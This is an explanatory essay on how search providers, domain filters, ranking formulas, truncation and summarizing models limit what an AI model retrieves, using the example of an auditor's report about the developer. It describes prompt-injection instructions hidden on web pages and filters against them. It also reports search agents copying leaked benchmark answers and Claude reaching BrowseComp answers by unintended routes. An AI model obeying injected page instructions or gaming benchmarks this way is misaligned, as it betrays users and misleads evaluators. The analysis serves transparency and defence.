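A change of provider may be visible in the context window. The excerpts might get longer, the titles might follow a different pattern, or a field such as the page's age might disappear. A model that saw both styles in one conversation would have reason to suspect a switch. But other software can remove these differences. Selvam and Ghosh converted all three providers' results to a single format to make their comparison fair, and Claude Desktop's 600-character limit has a similar effect. Claude Desktop can log the provider's name for the organization, but it doesn't export that entry at the default logging level.

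A search provider returns the best matches it has, and the list looks equally complete whether or not a better match exists elsewhere. If the auditor's report is missing, the model's context window looks the same whether no crawler has visited the site, the auditor has blocked crawlers, the search is using copies from last month, or the developer has chosen a provider with poor coverage of small sites, either to save money or for a worse reason.

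A model could test for some of the limits on its search results. To check for cached results, it could search for something that must have appeared today, such as a newspaper's front page. To check coverage, it could search for small sites it remembers from training. If these searches failed, the model would learn that its results were old or its index was narrow, but not who had caused this or why. Running the same query through a second provider would reveal more, but a model with a single search tool can't do that itself.

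These tests would miss a narrower index that a developer used only for queries about itself. The gateway feature shows that redirecting searches is technically routine, but there is no documented case of Anthropic or OpenAI choosing an index by subject. Even if a provider had poor coverage of every subject, it would be hard to blame the developer for it. Removing sites after retrieval requires a list of those sites, which an auditor could find. If the provider never crawled the auditor's site, no such list is needed, and the developer might not know that the auditor's report was missing.

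## Domain lists and safety filters

Even if the search provider has crawled the auditor's website, a filter may keep the model from seeing the report. The simplest kind is a domain filter, which either limits results to a list of sites (an allowlist) or excludes results from a list of sites (a blocklist).

In a sample request from OpenAI, a model looks up how doctors use semaglutide to treat diabetes. An allowlist limits the search to PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, and the sites of the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. An operator with a medical product has good reason to prefer these to forum posts. But the list also excludes every newspaper and university, so if a reporter uncovered a problem with the drug, the model could learn of it only after one of the listed sites published something about it. The sample also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which should make no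 difference because none of them is on the allowlist.

An allowlist excludes every site its author didn't think of, including sites that don't exist yet, while a blocklist excludes only the sites on it. The auditor's new website would therefore be missing from almost any allowlist without anyone meaning to exclude it, but it would be on a blocklist only if a person or automated process had put it there.

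### How an entry matches an address

In Anthropic's tools, a domain list entry is a bare domain such as example.com, with an optional path. According to Anthropic, example.com also covers subdomains such as docs.example.com, but docs.example.com covers only that subdomain. For web search, example.com/blog covers everything below that path. Operators can use an asterisk as a wildcard in the path but not in the domain. OpenAI's lists also include subdomains.

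Many newsletter and blog hosts give each writer a subdomain, so an operator who blocks such a host to filter out low-quality posts blocks every writer on it. If the auditor published the report as a newsletter on that host, the block would cover it too. The operator couldn't make an exception for the auditor by adding an allowlist, because Anthropic rejects any request that contains both an allowlist and a blocklist.

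Web fetch compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything. If an operator blocks example.com/blog in both web search and web fetch, search won't return the blog's posts, but Claude can still open one if it has the address. An allowlist made up entirely of path entries would presumably stop Claude from opening any page.

OpenAI lets operators list up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains, but only in the Responses API with the current version of its search tool. Anthropic doesn't give operators a number, but a long list can make a search fail. An AI developer that runs the search on its own servers could apply its own list of any length, although neither company's guide to its search tool describes such a list.

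### Lists set above the model and lists the model writes

In its September 2025 documentation, Anthropic described site lists that an organization could set for all its requests. A single request could add its own list, but only to narrow the organization's list, not to widen it. If the organization allowed sites A, B and C, a request for A alone would work, but a request for A and D would produce a validation error. The error goes to the program that sent the request. Claude presumably never starts work on that request, so it doesn't learn about the conflict. The rule lets a bank, for example, keep its teams from building products that search outside approved sites. Anthropic's current page on the search tool no longer states the rule, though it still refers to an organization's web search settings.

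Anthropic's *Tools* explains that operators can also put domain lists in the configuration of an agent that Anthropic hosts. Whoever defines the agent chooses the lists, and Claude works within them.

In Claude Code, Claude can write a domain list itself. According to Anthropic, it can limit any search to certain hosts or exclude some, for instance to get only a programming language's official documentation. Claude writes the list in its tool call, so the list is in its context window. If the search finds nothing useful, Claude can drop the list and search again.

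Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude filter results with its own code. Claude then has the filtering rule in its context, but not the pages the rule removed. If the code kept only pages containing the word "retired", it would drop the auditor's report, which uses "deprecated", even though neither Anthropic nor the operator had excluded it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies in its documentation whether the model can read the domain lists that operators set. Operators enter these lists in the same block of settings that turns on the search tool. The system prompt that Anthropic adds to requests with tools could mention the lists, but Anthropic doesn't say that it does. An operator can make sure the model knows about a list by describing it in the operator's own system prompt. A model that knows an allowlist limits it to five sites can tell the user that it found nothing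 on those sites, whereas it might otherwise conclude that nothing has been published anywhere.

### When Claude can find a page but not open it

A block on opening pages is much easier to notice than a block on searching. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists an error code, "url_not_allowed", for addresses that a domain filter blocks. If a page fails to load because of an ordinary HTTP error, Claude gets "url_not_accessible" instead, so it can tell a block from a broken website. But "url_not_allowed" also covers "model restrictions", a phrase Anthropic doesn't explain there, so Claude can't tell who is responsible for the block.

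Some controls apply only to opening pages. Administrators of Claude's desktop app can set a list of allowed network hosts, which Anthropic says covers web fetch but not web search. In Claude Code, users can block fetching from a particular domain, but they can only allow or deny the search tool as a whole. In either product, Claude could see the title and address of the auditor's report in its search results but be unable to open it. This is a marked omission, because Claude knows that the report exists and can tell the user where to read it.

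A filter on search removes the title and address too, and Claude can't easily use web fetch to get around it. The tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in a user's message, in search results or on a page Claude has opened, because an attacker could otherwise trick Claude into leaking confidential data inside an address. This restriction also means Claude can't check whether a page still exists by entering an address it remembers from training.

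### Filters on what a page contains

Developers and search providers can also exclude pages because of what they contain. Search engines commonly filter out malicious sites and illegal material. Pages with hidden instructions are an added danger for AI models. Anthropic's guide to its search tool doesn't describe any content filters, and OpenAI's instructions on filtering cover only domain lists, so outsiders can't tell from these documents which content filters the two companies run.

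**Malicious sites.** The best-documented check is the domain safety check that Claude Code runs before it fetches a page. Users can turn it off in the settings. In *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, Shilkov found that the program sends the site's name to an address on claude.ai. When he asked about his own site, the reply contained only the domain and the value "true" for whether Claude Code could fetch it. He guessed that Anthropic keeps a list of malicious domains and may also consider robots.txt files and copyright problems, but he called the exact rules opaque.

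The case for such a check is strong for a coding assistant, which may download and run a file. It is weaker for a chatbot that only reads text, though a chatbot can still pass a dangerous link to its user. Security filters often wrongly block sites with little history because attackers constantly register new domains, so they could block the auditor's website, which is also new. A hacked newspaper site can also stay on a blocklist after its owners have cleaned it up.

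**Illegal material.** Few people would object to a filter against images of child sexual abuse, and search providers have legal and moral reasons to run one. A filter that matches images against known ones should rarely remove other material. A filter that blocks text by subject is much cruder and could remove court reports, research and advice for victims. It could also remove a news story about an AI company whose image generator had produced such material, and a model would need that kind of story to assess the company.

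**Hidden instructions.** An attacker can put instructions on a page, perhaps in white letters on a white background, for an AI model to ignore its user and send private files somewhere. A developer could have a second model read each result first and drop any page or passage that appears to contain instructions for an AI. But this filter might also drop a security researcher's article that quotes such an attack to explain it.

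This kind of filter causes particular problems when a model is looking for evidence about its own developer. Suppose the auditor's report includes a note to any Claude model that reads it, explaining how the auditor inspected the stored weights and how to confirm that the report is genuine. Because the note addresses an AI directly and suggests an action, it looks a lot like an attack, and the filter may block it. The developer could avoid this by letting the text through with an instruction to treat it only as information, but then users would depend on the model to resist real attacks.

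**Copyright and legal removals.** In the United States, copyright holders can ask search engines to remove links to infringing pages, and a search engine that complies gets some protection from lawsuits. In the European Union, people can ask a search engine to drop certain outdated or irrelevant pages from searches for their name. The pages stay online, and people can still find them with other queries. These rules protect authors and private individuals, but a search engine that receives huge numbers of requests can't investigate each one closely.

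If the auditor's report quoted internal emails at length, the company that owned them could file a copyright complaint. If the report named an employee, it might disappear from searches for that person but still appear in searches for the company. Google sometimes notes at the bottom of a results page that it has removed links after a copyright complaint. The results Claude receives from Anthropic's tool have no documented field for such a notice.

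### What a filtered search returns

Anthropic documents an error code for a failed search and an empty list for one that matches nothing, but it doesn't describe separately what happens when a filter removes the matches. The most natural reading is that the search succeeded and there was nothing left to return:

| Event | What Claude receives | Does Anthropic document it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search runs and matches nothing | An empty list | Yes |
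| The search fails | An error code | Yes |
| A filter removes every match | Probably an empty list | No |
| A filter removes some of the matches | Probably an ordinary list | No |
| Claude tries to open a page on a blocked site | "url_not_allowed" | Yes |
| Claude tries to open a page and gets an HTTP error | "url_not_accessible" | Yes |

When a filter removes only some of the matches, the number of pages Claude receives can depend on when the filter runs. Suppose that 40 pages match a query, the tool returns ten, and the blocked page, the auditor's report, would have ranked first. If the blocklist applies before the provider picks its top ten, Claude still receives ten pages, the ones that would have ranked second to eleventh. If it applies afterward, Claude receives nine. Receiving nine pages would be only weak evidence of filtering, because the number of results can vary for other reasons.

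Anthropic doesn't say when its filter runs. Its error code "request_too_large" means that the search request is too big, "typically because of a long domain filter list", so the list seems to be sent with the query to whatever service runs the search, which could then apply it before choosing results. This error is also the only documented way a search filter could leave a trace in Claude's context window. Claude would have to know what usually causes the error to recognize that trace, and a list with one extra site wouldn't trigger the error.

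If a dozen searches on unrelated subjects all return pages from the same five sites, Claude has good reason to suspect a strict allowlist. A blocklist of five sites is harder to detect because the rest of the web is still available and the results look normal. Claude would have to infer the blocklist from repeated failures to find pages it already knew about. A developer could make detection even harder by lowering a site's ranking instead of removing it.

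A tool could report its filtering with a line such as "a domain filter removed two results". This would disclose the omission without revealing the blocked pages. Neither company documents such a line for search. A developer might reasonably leave it out, because a filter against malicious sites works better if attackers can't easily test what gets through.

### Blocklists for benchmarks

When developers test their models, they remove pages from the models' searches. Many benchmarks have public questions, and the answers are often online too. A model that finds the answers can copy them, and its score then overstates its ability.

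In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks, measured how often search agents retrieve copies of the questions they are being tested on. They ran three of Perplexity's agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They recorded every source the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the test questions on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. Each agent retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. The rate was roughly 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA.

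The agents did better on Humanity's Last Exam questions for which they had found a copy, by more than 10 percentage points for one agent and about 20 for another. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which supports the explanation that the agents had been using the posted answers. In some logs, an agent dropped its own calculation in favor of the answer it had found.

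The effect on a whole benchmark is small. If the 15% means percentage points, blocking Hugging Face would lower the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point, which can still matter when leading models have similar scores. The count is also rough, because the researchers looked only for addresses that contained "huggingface" and a short string such as "hle". This misses copies on other sites, and it could count an unrelated Hugging Face page about athletes, since "athlete" contains "hle".

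The study also shows why blocking one site may not be enough. Blocking Hugging Face reduced overall accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA much less than turning search off did. Some of the remaining benefit presumably came from legitimate research, but papers and blogs can contain test questions too. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on both tests fell below their normal level, which is consistent with later pages having leaked answers. However, this filter relies on dates in page metadata and can miss pages without them. Han and colleagues recommend using several filters together and disclosing them alongside the results.

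The same weakness would limit a developer that tried to hide a widely copied report. It would have to find and block each copy, including copies that appeared later, whereas it could block a report that exists only on the auditor's website with a single entry.

Anthropic published the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam in an appendix to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and safety. It also revised the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding that the model had reached some BrowseComp answers in unintended ways. According to the revised card, an improved detection method flagged 11 such cases in the multi-agent test. Anthropic added to its blocklist and reran those questions. Claude still answered eight of them correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

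In the single-agent test, the improved method flagged three more cases. Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent score also fell by 0.24 percentage points after losing three answers, which fits a benchmark of about 1,250 questions. The single-agent correction may be slightly too harsh, since Claude got most of the other flagged questions right on a second attempt. In the multi-agent test, ordinary variation between runs could explain one or more of the three lost answers.

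Anthropic disclosed these revisions even though they made its own results look slightly worse, which is reasonable evidence that it tested in good faith. The revisions also show that Anthropic can compile a list of unwanted pages, keep them out of a model's searches and update the list when it finds a gap. The same procedure would block a critical report about the company, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents using a blocklist that way.

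Without that kind of disclosure, outsiders can struggle to tell whether a filter exists. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspected that several of the search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. That is plausible, but a blocklist containing huggingface.co would have produced the same logs.

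## Ranking and reranking

If the auditor's report gets past the filters, it still has to outrank other pages on the subject. Hundreds of pages may match the query "independent audit Anthropic retired model weights", but a search tool usually passes on only a handful. If Claude receives ten results, it won't see the page ranked eleventh.

### From many candidates to a few

Most search systems rank pages in stages because carefully scoring every page in an index would take too long. Together AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, describes a fast first stage that collects as many potentially relevant pages as possible and a slower second stage that puts them in order.

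The first stage often uses both keyword search, such as BM25, and neural search, often called embedding search. Neural search represents the query and each page as lists of numbers, known as embeddings, and picks the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It can therefore connect "deprecated" in the report with "retired" in the query. The pages that the two methods find make up the candidate set.

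The system then merges the two lists and runs a reranker on the result. The reranker is usually a cross-encoder, a model that processes the query and a page together and scores how well they match. This lets it take account of what the particular query needs, whereas an embedding model has normally processed the page before anyone entered the query. But a cross-encoder has to run once for every page it scores, which is practical for a hundred candidates but not for billions of pages.

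MongoDB, a database company that sells both steps, claims that together they improve retrieval quality by up to 30%. Perplexity says its search engine also works in stages. Fast keyword and embedding scores narrow the candidates, and cross-encoders then refine the results. Bratseth quotes Perplexity's description on the blog of Vespa, which makes software for this kind of ranking.

Other systems give all the candidates to a language model at once and have it write out a new order. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) proposes two reasons why such rerankers favor pages near the top of the list they receive: the model's architecture, and training examples in which relevant pages appear more often in some positions than in others. If the model leaves out a page, a common fix is to add it at the end of the new list. Reranking can therefore leave mistakes from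 the first stage uncorrected.

### Merging two lists

A BM25 score might be 14.2 and an embedding score 0.81, and adding them would make no sense. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, avoided the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each page's rank:

score = the sum, over all the lists, of 1 / (k + the page's rank in that list)

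They set the constant k to 60 after a pilot experiment. This constant limits how much a page can gain from a very high rank in a single list. In their tests, the merged ranking beat the best individual ranking by about 4% to 5% on average. Developers still use the formula. For example, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of sum in *Fail Loudly* to help an AI agent find the right data files.

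Suppose keyword search ranks the auditor's report third and embedding search ranks it eighth. Suppose also that the developer lowers the score of any site with little history by 10%. This rule could have an honest purpose, since spammers constantly open new sites.

| Page | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A page ranked 5th in both lists | 1/65 + 1/65 | 0.0308 |
| The report, without a penalty | 1/63 + 1/68 | 0.0306 |
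| A page ranked 10th in both lists | 1/70 + 1/70 | 0.0286 |
| The report, with a 10% penalty | 0.9 × 0.0306 | 0.0275 |
| A page ranked 13th in both lists | 1/73 + 1/73 | 0.0274 |

The penalty lowers the report's score from about that of a page ranked fifth in both lists to about that of a page ranked 13th in both. If the two methods agree on the order of all the other pages, the report drops from fifth place to twelfth, so a tool that returns ten results leaves it out.

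This small penalty has a large effect because the formula produces scores that are close together. With k = 60, a page ranked tenth in both lists scores only 13% less than a page ranked first in both. With k = 10, the same penalty would move the report only from about fifth to about seventh, and Claude would still receive it. The choice of k can therefore determine whether a penalized page drops a couple of places or drops out of the results, even though it has little effect on overall ranking quality. In one of Cormack and colleagues' pilot tests, average precision, a standard measure of that quality, was 0.2123 with k = 10 and 0.2145 with k = 60, and they concluded that the choice "was not critical".

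The formula also gives low scores to pages that only one method finds. If each list stops at 50 pages, a page that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.0164. Even a page that comes 50th in both lists scores more, at 0.0182. An auditor's page that used unusual vocabulary could therefore rank lower even without a penalty.

The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it comes before or after the reranker. If it comes before, a reranker that processes the top 50 candidates can still move the report up from twelfth place, but nothing later in the ranking can reverse a penalty that comes after.

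### What a developer can adjust

A developer that runs its own ranking has at least six settings to work with:

- It can favor recent pages, which helps with news and prices but pushes down an old investigation that is still accurate.
- It can favor sites with authority, judged by links, traffic or reputation, which a new site has had no time to earn.
- It can boost publishers with which it has a contract.
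- It can penalize particular sites, or kinds of site, without removing them.
- It can choose the examples that train the reranker. If the people who label those examples prefer official pages to independent ones, the reranker will learn to do the same, and no line of code will name a site.
- It can set the cut-off. Passing on five results instead of ten costs less, and it also drops every page in sixth to tenth place.

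The most detailed public account of a working system is the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit in the antitrust case against Google that contains notes of a conversation with an expert witness. Google combines more than 100 raw signals, including links between pages, 13 months of data on which results people clicked, and a model called RankEmbed that compares embeddings. A separate measure scores the quality of each page. Components called "twiddlers" then reorder results that the system has already selected.

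The notes also describe a boost that Google announced to website developers, under which searches from phones would favor sites that work well on phones. Google engineers can open a debugging screen that lists each result's score on each main signal, so they could see why a page ranked low. Someone who has only the search results could not. The names of several signals are blacked out in the public version of the notes.

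The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google supplies search results to Gemini, its AI model, through FastSearch instead of the full ranking. FastSearch is based on RankEmbed signals and is faster than ordinary Google Search, but it retrieves fewer documents and gives lower-quality results. According to the engineer, RankEmbed works well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. A query about audits of retired model weights is surely rare, so Gemini could miss the report for a reason unrelated to its subject. Search Engine Journal quotes an observer who guesses that FastSearch also skips some of Google's spam and quality signals.

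Other companies can use Google's search results through its Vertex AI cloud service. The court found that they receive information from the results but not the ranked results themselves, because Google wants to protect its intellectual property. These companies can't check the order of the results. The court also cited testimony that Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on Bing's ranking, which determines the order of Copilot's citations.

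Outsiders can inspect little of this. According to PPC Land, the court ordered Google to share user data behind RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but that order doesn't give the public or auditors the ranking code. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published their ranking code either. OpenAI could be ranking its publishing partners higher, but this is undocumented.

### Whether order matters once a page is in

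A model may make better use of a selected page when it is listed first than when it is listed fifth. Researchers call this position bias, which *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a significant change in a model's performance depending on where the passage with the answer appears. Ideally, the order of the passages would not affect performance.

In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026) gave small OpenAI models 90 shopping queries with seven to ten search results each and had them pick the three most relevant results. Smirnov then ran each query six more times with something changed, such as the order of the results, their web addresses, the prompt or the model. For 48 of the 90 queries, at least one result was picked in all seven runs. With random picking, that would happen for fewer than two queries.

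Random picking is a weak comparison, since a model that recognized the best pages would also be consistent. Smirnov argues that nearly all the results were relevant, but the paper's example casts some doubt on this. In a search for Starbucks gift cards, the models picked Starbucks's own page in only two of seven runs, and that page's snippet was mostly phrases such as "Carousel content with 3 slides". Still, the 48 cases show that a model often makes the same choice when the order of the results changes. For gpt-5-mini, the web address mattered more than the snippet's text.

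Smirnov also trained a small model to rewrite snippets so that they would be picked more often. The training worked only when the model had the competing snippets too. A page's chances of being picked therefore seem to depend partly on which other pages remain in the results, and a developer could make a page less likely to be picked, without changing it, by surrounding it with stronger ones.

*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) found a far stronger effect of order. The study gave six models simulated search results containing exactly two sources, both based on product reviews with invented brand names, and recorded which source each answer cited first. Across 252,000 trials, it varied one feature at a time. When the sources differed only in position, the odds that the model cited the first-listed source first were about 1,800 to 1 or higher in every model. Estimates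 this extreme are rough, but the direction is clear. All six models also tended to cite a source dated 2026 before one dated 2019, while headings and lists made little difference.

The design probably exaggerates the effect of result order in ordinary searches. About 86% of the answers contained only one web address, so a model with two equally good sources had to choose between them, and taking the first is an easy way to do that.

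*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) used more realistic searches. GPT-5.4 researched 129 everyday questions with its own queries, each of which returned five pages. It cited 85.1% of the pages that initially appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that initially appeared in fifth place. But search engines try to put better pages first, so this gap reflects page quality as well as position.

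To separate them, Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of pages that had appeared in the same search and supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages, kept the rest of the research unchanged, and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again. A page's citation rate was 7.9 percentage points higher when it ranked above its competitor, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In 56 other pairs, the difference was exactly zero, with a margin of 5.4 points either way. GPT-5.4 typically cited six pages per answer, so it seldom had to choose between the two.

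If a model reads every result and cites many of them, a page may lose very little by falling from third place to eighth. But if the search tool returns only ten results, the model won't see a page that falls from eighth to twelfth. The cut-off therefore matters more than the exact order above it, at least for systems like the one in *CITECHOICE*.

### One false page at the top

Adding a page to the search results can change a model's answers more than moving one already there. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The search tool combined BM25 with embeddings and returned ten results. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly in normal searches. When the researchers put one convincing false article at the top of the first search's results, GPT-5's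 accuracy fell to 18.2%, although the accurate articles were still available and the model could keep searching.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the false article was absent from the normal searches. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI agents that write long research reports and found that one misleading document raised the average rate of false conclusions from 0% to 54.7%. The document's search rank had limited influence, while its apparent authority and style mattered more. A developer that wanted to mislead its model might therefore gain more from adding one authoritative-looking page anywhere in the results than from carefully reordering genuine ones.

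### The model's own preferences

Models also favor some items because of who published them. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested this with pairs of items from two sources, one of which the model tended to prefer. Each item appeared under both source names and in both positions. Models picked the same item more often when it carried the preferred name. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that such preferences can outweigh even a strong position bias, as they did in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

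These preferences tend to be similar across models, according to *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which suggests that models learn many of them from shared training data. Even if a neutral search engine ranked the auditor's report first, a model might give more weight to a famous newspaper's summary of Anthropic's announcement. The developer has some influence over this weighting too, since it trains the model.

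Zhang and colleagues found that most of the AI search services they studied cited less popular sites, on average, than those Google and Bing returned. The pages these services cited were also somewhat easier to read. These differences could come from either the search tools or the models.

### Why a demotion is hard to notice

A model can't distinguish a demoted page from one that wasn't relevant enough, because both are missing from the results and the pages ranked above them are genuine. The results in *CITECHOICE* were ordered but had no scores or rank numbers, and Anthropic doesn't document a score in the results of its own tool. Without scores, Claude can't tell whether the auditor's report was excluded by a narrow or a wide margin, or whether it would have been included without a penalty.

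Searching for the report's exact title is the obvious test for suppression, but it can be misleading. Suppose the title search puts the report first in both lists. With the 10% penalty, its score is 0.0295, which puts it seventh if the methods agree on the other pages. Claude finds the report and may conclude that nobody is suppressing it. But the same penalty pushes the report out of the top ten when Claude searches by subject, which is the only way to find a report it has never heard of. Seventh place is a little odd for an exact title, but the tests of title searches showed that keyword search fairly often misses the page with that title even without interference.

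People also find it hard to detect a manipulated ranking. In the workshops described in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), participants searched for "Tylenol" and saw results in which an irrelevant biography had been moved up the list. They accepted the ranking as genuine at first and became suspicious only after the organizers repeatedly asked them to look at individual results. Moving a page down would be even harder to notice, because it doesn't put an out-of-place page in front of the reader.

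A demotion can reinforce itself when clicks affect ranking. Google once used a signal that compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked it. According to the engineer's notes, position biased this signal, because the first result attracts clicks even when the second is just as good. A page that starts low gets few clicks, which then seems to justify its low rank. Google corrected the signal for position, but a developer that trained a reranker on uncorrected clicks could make a temporary penalty last.

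### Every ranking favors something

A search tool that returns ten pages out of hundreds has to rank some above others, and no order is neutral. Sorting by date favors the newest pages, and sorting by links favors sites that are already well known. Google had good reasons for some of its interventions in its rankings. Advertisers had built huge sites full of worthless text to attract searchers, so its engineers developed new quality signals. After reports that a search for "did the Holocaust occur" returned a Holocaust denier's page first, Google changed its system to put reliable results first.

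Evidence that a developer influences search results is not evidence of bad faith. If a developer boosts established sites and the auditor's new site ranks lower as a result, the most likely reason for the rule is that new sites are often spam. A rule that depends on what a page concludes about the developer would be suspicious. A general penalty on new sites should lower the ranking of a new site's report on a rival company just as much. If reports on rivals regularly ranked well while similar reports on the developer did not, an honest general rule would be a much less plausible explanation.

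A general ranking rule can still favor the developer that wrote it. Many sites link to Anthropic's website, and it has a long history, so a boost for authority would probably place Anthropic's announcement above the auditor's report, even though the rule names neither. A developer might adopt the boost to keep out spam, or partly for this side effect, and the ranking would be the same either way.

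## Snippets, token limits and summaries

Even if the auditor's report ranks fourth, within the top ten, Claude may receive only part of it, because search tools routinely shorten pages before a model reads them.

Developers limit how much text a search returns mainly because of cost. Anthropic estimates that an average web page of 10 kB takes up about 2,500 tokens, a large documentation page about 25,000 and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. Ten average pages would add 25,000 tokens to the context window, and ten papers would add more than a million. The operator pays for all of these tokens, and the user waits longer for an answer. Long pages can also use up the context window. OpenAI limits it to 128,000 tokens for web search, even for models that can otherwise read more, so a single long paper could nearly fill it.

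Shortening the retrieved text can also improve answers. According to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), much of the text a search brings into context is irrelevant and makes the response worse.

Search tools shorten pages in four main ways:

- **Fixed limit:** the tool keeps a set number of characters or tokens, often from the start of the page, and drops the rest.
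- **Excerpts:** software picks the passages that best match the query.
- **Summary:** a second model reads the page and writes a shorter text.
- **Code:** a program selects from the results, and the model reads only the program's output.

### Limits and excerpts

On OpenRouter, the default amount of text per search result depends on the search engine. Parallel returns 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, while Exa returns excerpts relevant to the query that typically total 2,000 to 4,000 characters. Operators can instead choose a low, medium or high setting, which for Exa means up to 5,000, 15,000 or 30,000 characters per result, so "low" can give the model more text than the default. They can also set an exact limit for Exa, Parallel or Perplexity, from 1 to 100,000 characters.

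A length limit doesn't determine which text is kept. OpenRouter doesn't explain whether Parallel fills its 1,500 characters with text from the top of the page or with selected passages.

Exa puts "[...]" between excerpts from different parts of a page. The mark shows that text was omitted, but not whether the gap is one sentence or twenty pages. In OpenRouter's sample, the marks appear only between excerpts, not before the first or after the last, so a single excerpt from the middle of a long report might have no mark.

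OpenAI has two settings that are easy to confuse. One, search_context_size, controls how much text from search results the model gets before it answers. Operators can choose low, medium or high, but OpenAI doesn't tie these to exact token counts or guarantee a number of sources. The other, return_token_budget, limits how much text the tool can return across a reasoning model's whole run of searches. Its only values are "default" and "unlimited", and OpenAI recommends "unlimited" for demanding research that might otherwise stop at the cap.

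OpenAI doesn't give the size of the default budget in its guide or describe what the model receives when the budget runs out. A model could use most of it on Anthropic's announcements and news coverage before reaching the auditor's report. If the budget then ran out, the model might not be told why its search had ended.

### Summaries by a second model

Claude Code's tool for opening web pages, WebFetch, usually gives Claude a second model's answer instead of the page. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude supplies an address and a prompt describing what to find on the page. The tool downloads the page, converts it to simple formatted text and cuts it at a fixed character limit. A small, fast model then answers Claude's prompt from the remaining text.

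Anthropic calls this "lossy by design". It warns that if the answer says a page doesn't mention something, this "may only mean the prompt didn't ask about it". According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, in October 2025 the limit was 100 KB of text and the second model was Claude Haiku 3.5. That model was told to be concise and to quote no more than 125 characters from any source, so it had to paraphrase any passage longer than about 20 words.

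When Claude uses Claude Code to read a file on the user's computer and the file is too long, it gets the first part with a "PARTIAL view" notice, which includes how much it received and how to read more. Anthropic describes no such notice for WebFetch. The tool may add a warning when it cuts a page, but the warning would go to the second model, whose answer to Claude may not repeat it.

Claude can tell little from the answer alone. In older versions, for example, when Anthropic's API was overloaded, the error message could reach Claude as if it were text from the page. Anthropic fixed this bug in version 2.1.212.

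Like Claude Code, the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents uses a second model in its page-opening tool. This is the toolkit's default, but developers can choose to pass on the page's text directly.

Whoever writes the second model's instructions has considerable influence over the summary. A developer could tell it to leave out unconfirmed allegations about the company, or to describe them in milder words. There is no documented case of either. A summarizing model could also do something similar without being told to, for instance by dropping a qualification it treats as a minor detail.

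### Filters that Claude writes

Anthropic's name for the filtering that Claude does with its own code is dynamic filtering, which the company introduced in February 2026. With the basic search tool, every result goes into Claude's context window. With dynamic filtering, a search has four steps:

1. Claude writes a program that calls the search tool and contains a rule for selecting from the results.
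2. The search results go to the program and not into Claude's context window.
3. The program applies the rule and outputs what it has kept.
4. Claude reads the output and then answers, or searches again.

The rule might keep only pages from 2026, or only paragraphs that mention "weights". Claude writes the rule before reading that search's results, so it has to guess what useful passages will look like. Newer versions of the tool have dynamic filtering on by default and also offer it when Claude opens pages. Operators can turn it off by setting allowed_callers to "direct", which makes Claude call the search tool directly instead of through a program.

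Anthropic tested the feature on two benchmarks, with these results:

| Model | BrowseComp accuracy | DeepSearchQA F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% → 46.6% | 52.6% → 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% → 61.6% | 69.8% → 77.3% |

An F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found. Anthropic reports an average improvement of 11%, which matches the average gain in percentage points. Claude used 24% fewer input tokens. Weighted by price, total token use fell for Sonnet but rose for Opus, because writing code uses tokens too.

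These are large gains, though Anthropic was testing its own product. The benchmarks also suit the method, since each question specifies the kind of answer needed. They don't measure how often Claude filters out a caveat it wasn't looking for.

*Needle in the Web* (2025), a benchmark for finding particular web pages, tested three open-source agents, only one of which could run Python code. That agent often decided whether a page contained the required information by searching its text for exact strings, and the paper links this method to the agent's particularly low accuracy. Claude may well write better filters, but any filter that looks for exact words can miss a page that uses different ones, as in the earlier example of "retired" and "deprecated".

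In this case Claude chooses what to remove, although the developer can influence the choice through training. If the developer rewarded a model heavily for saving tokens, for example, the model might learn to filter too aggressively. But Claude can read its own code, and it could make the cuts visible by having the program output a line such as "kept 3 of 24 paragraphs" or list the headings of the sections it dropped.

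The API response can include results that Claude never read, so Anthropic lets operators set response_inclusion to "excluded". Once the program has finished, the API omits the results that went into it from the response. The setting changes only what the operator receives. Claude reads the program's output either way, and token usage stays the same.

### One report, shortened four ways
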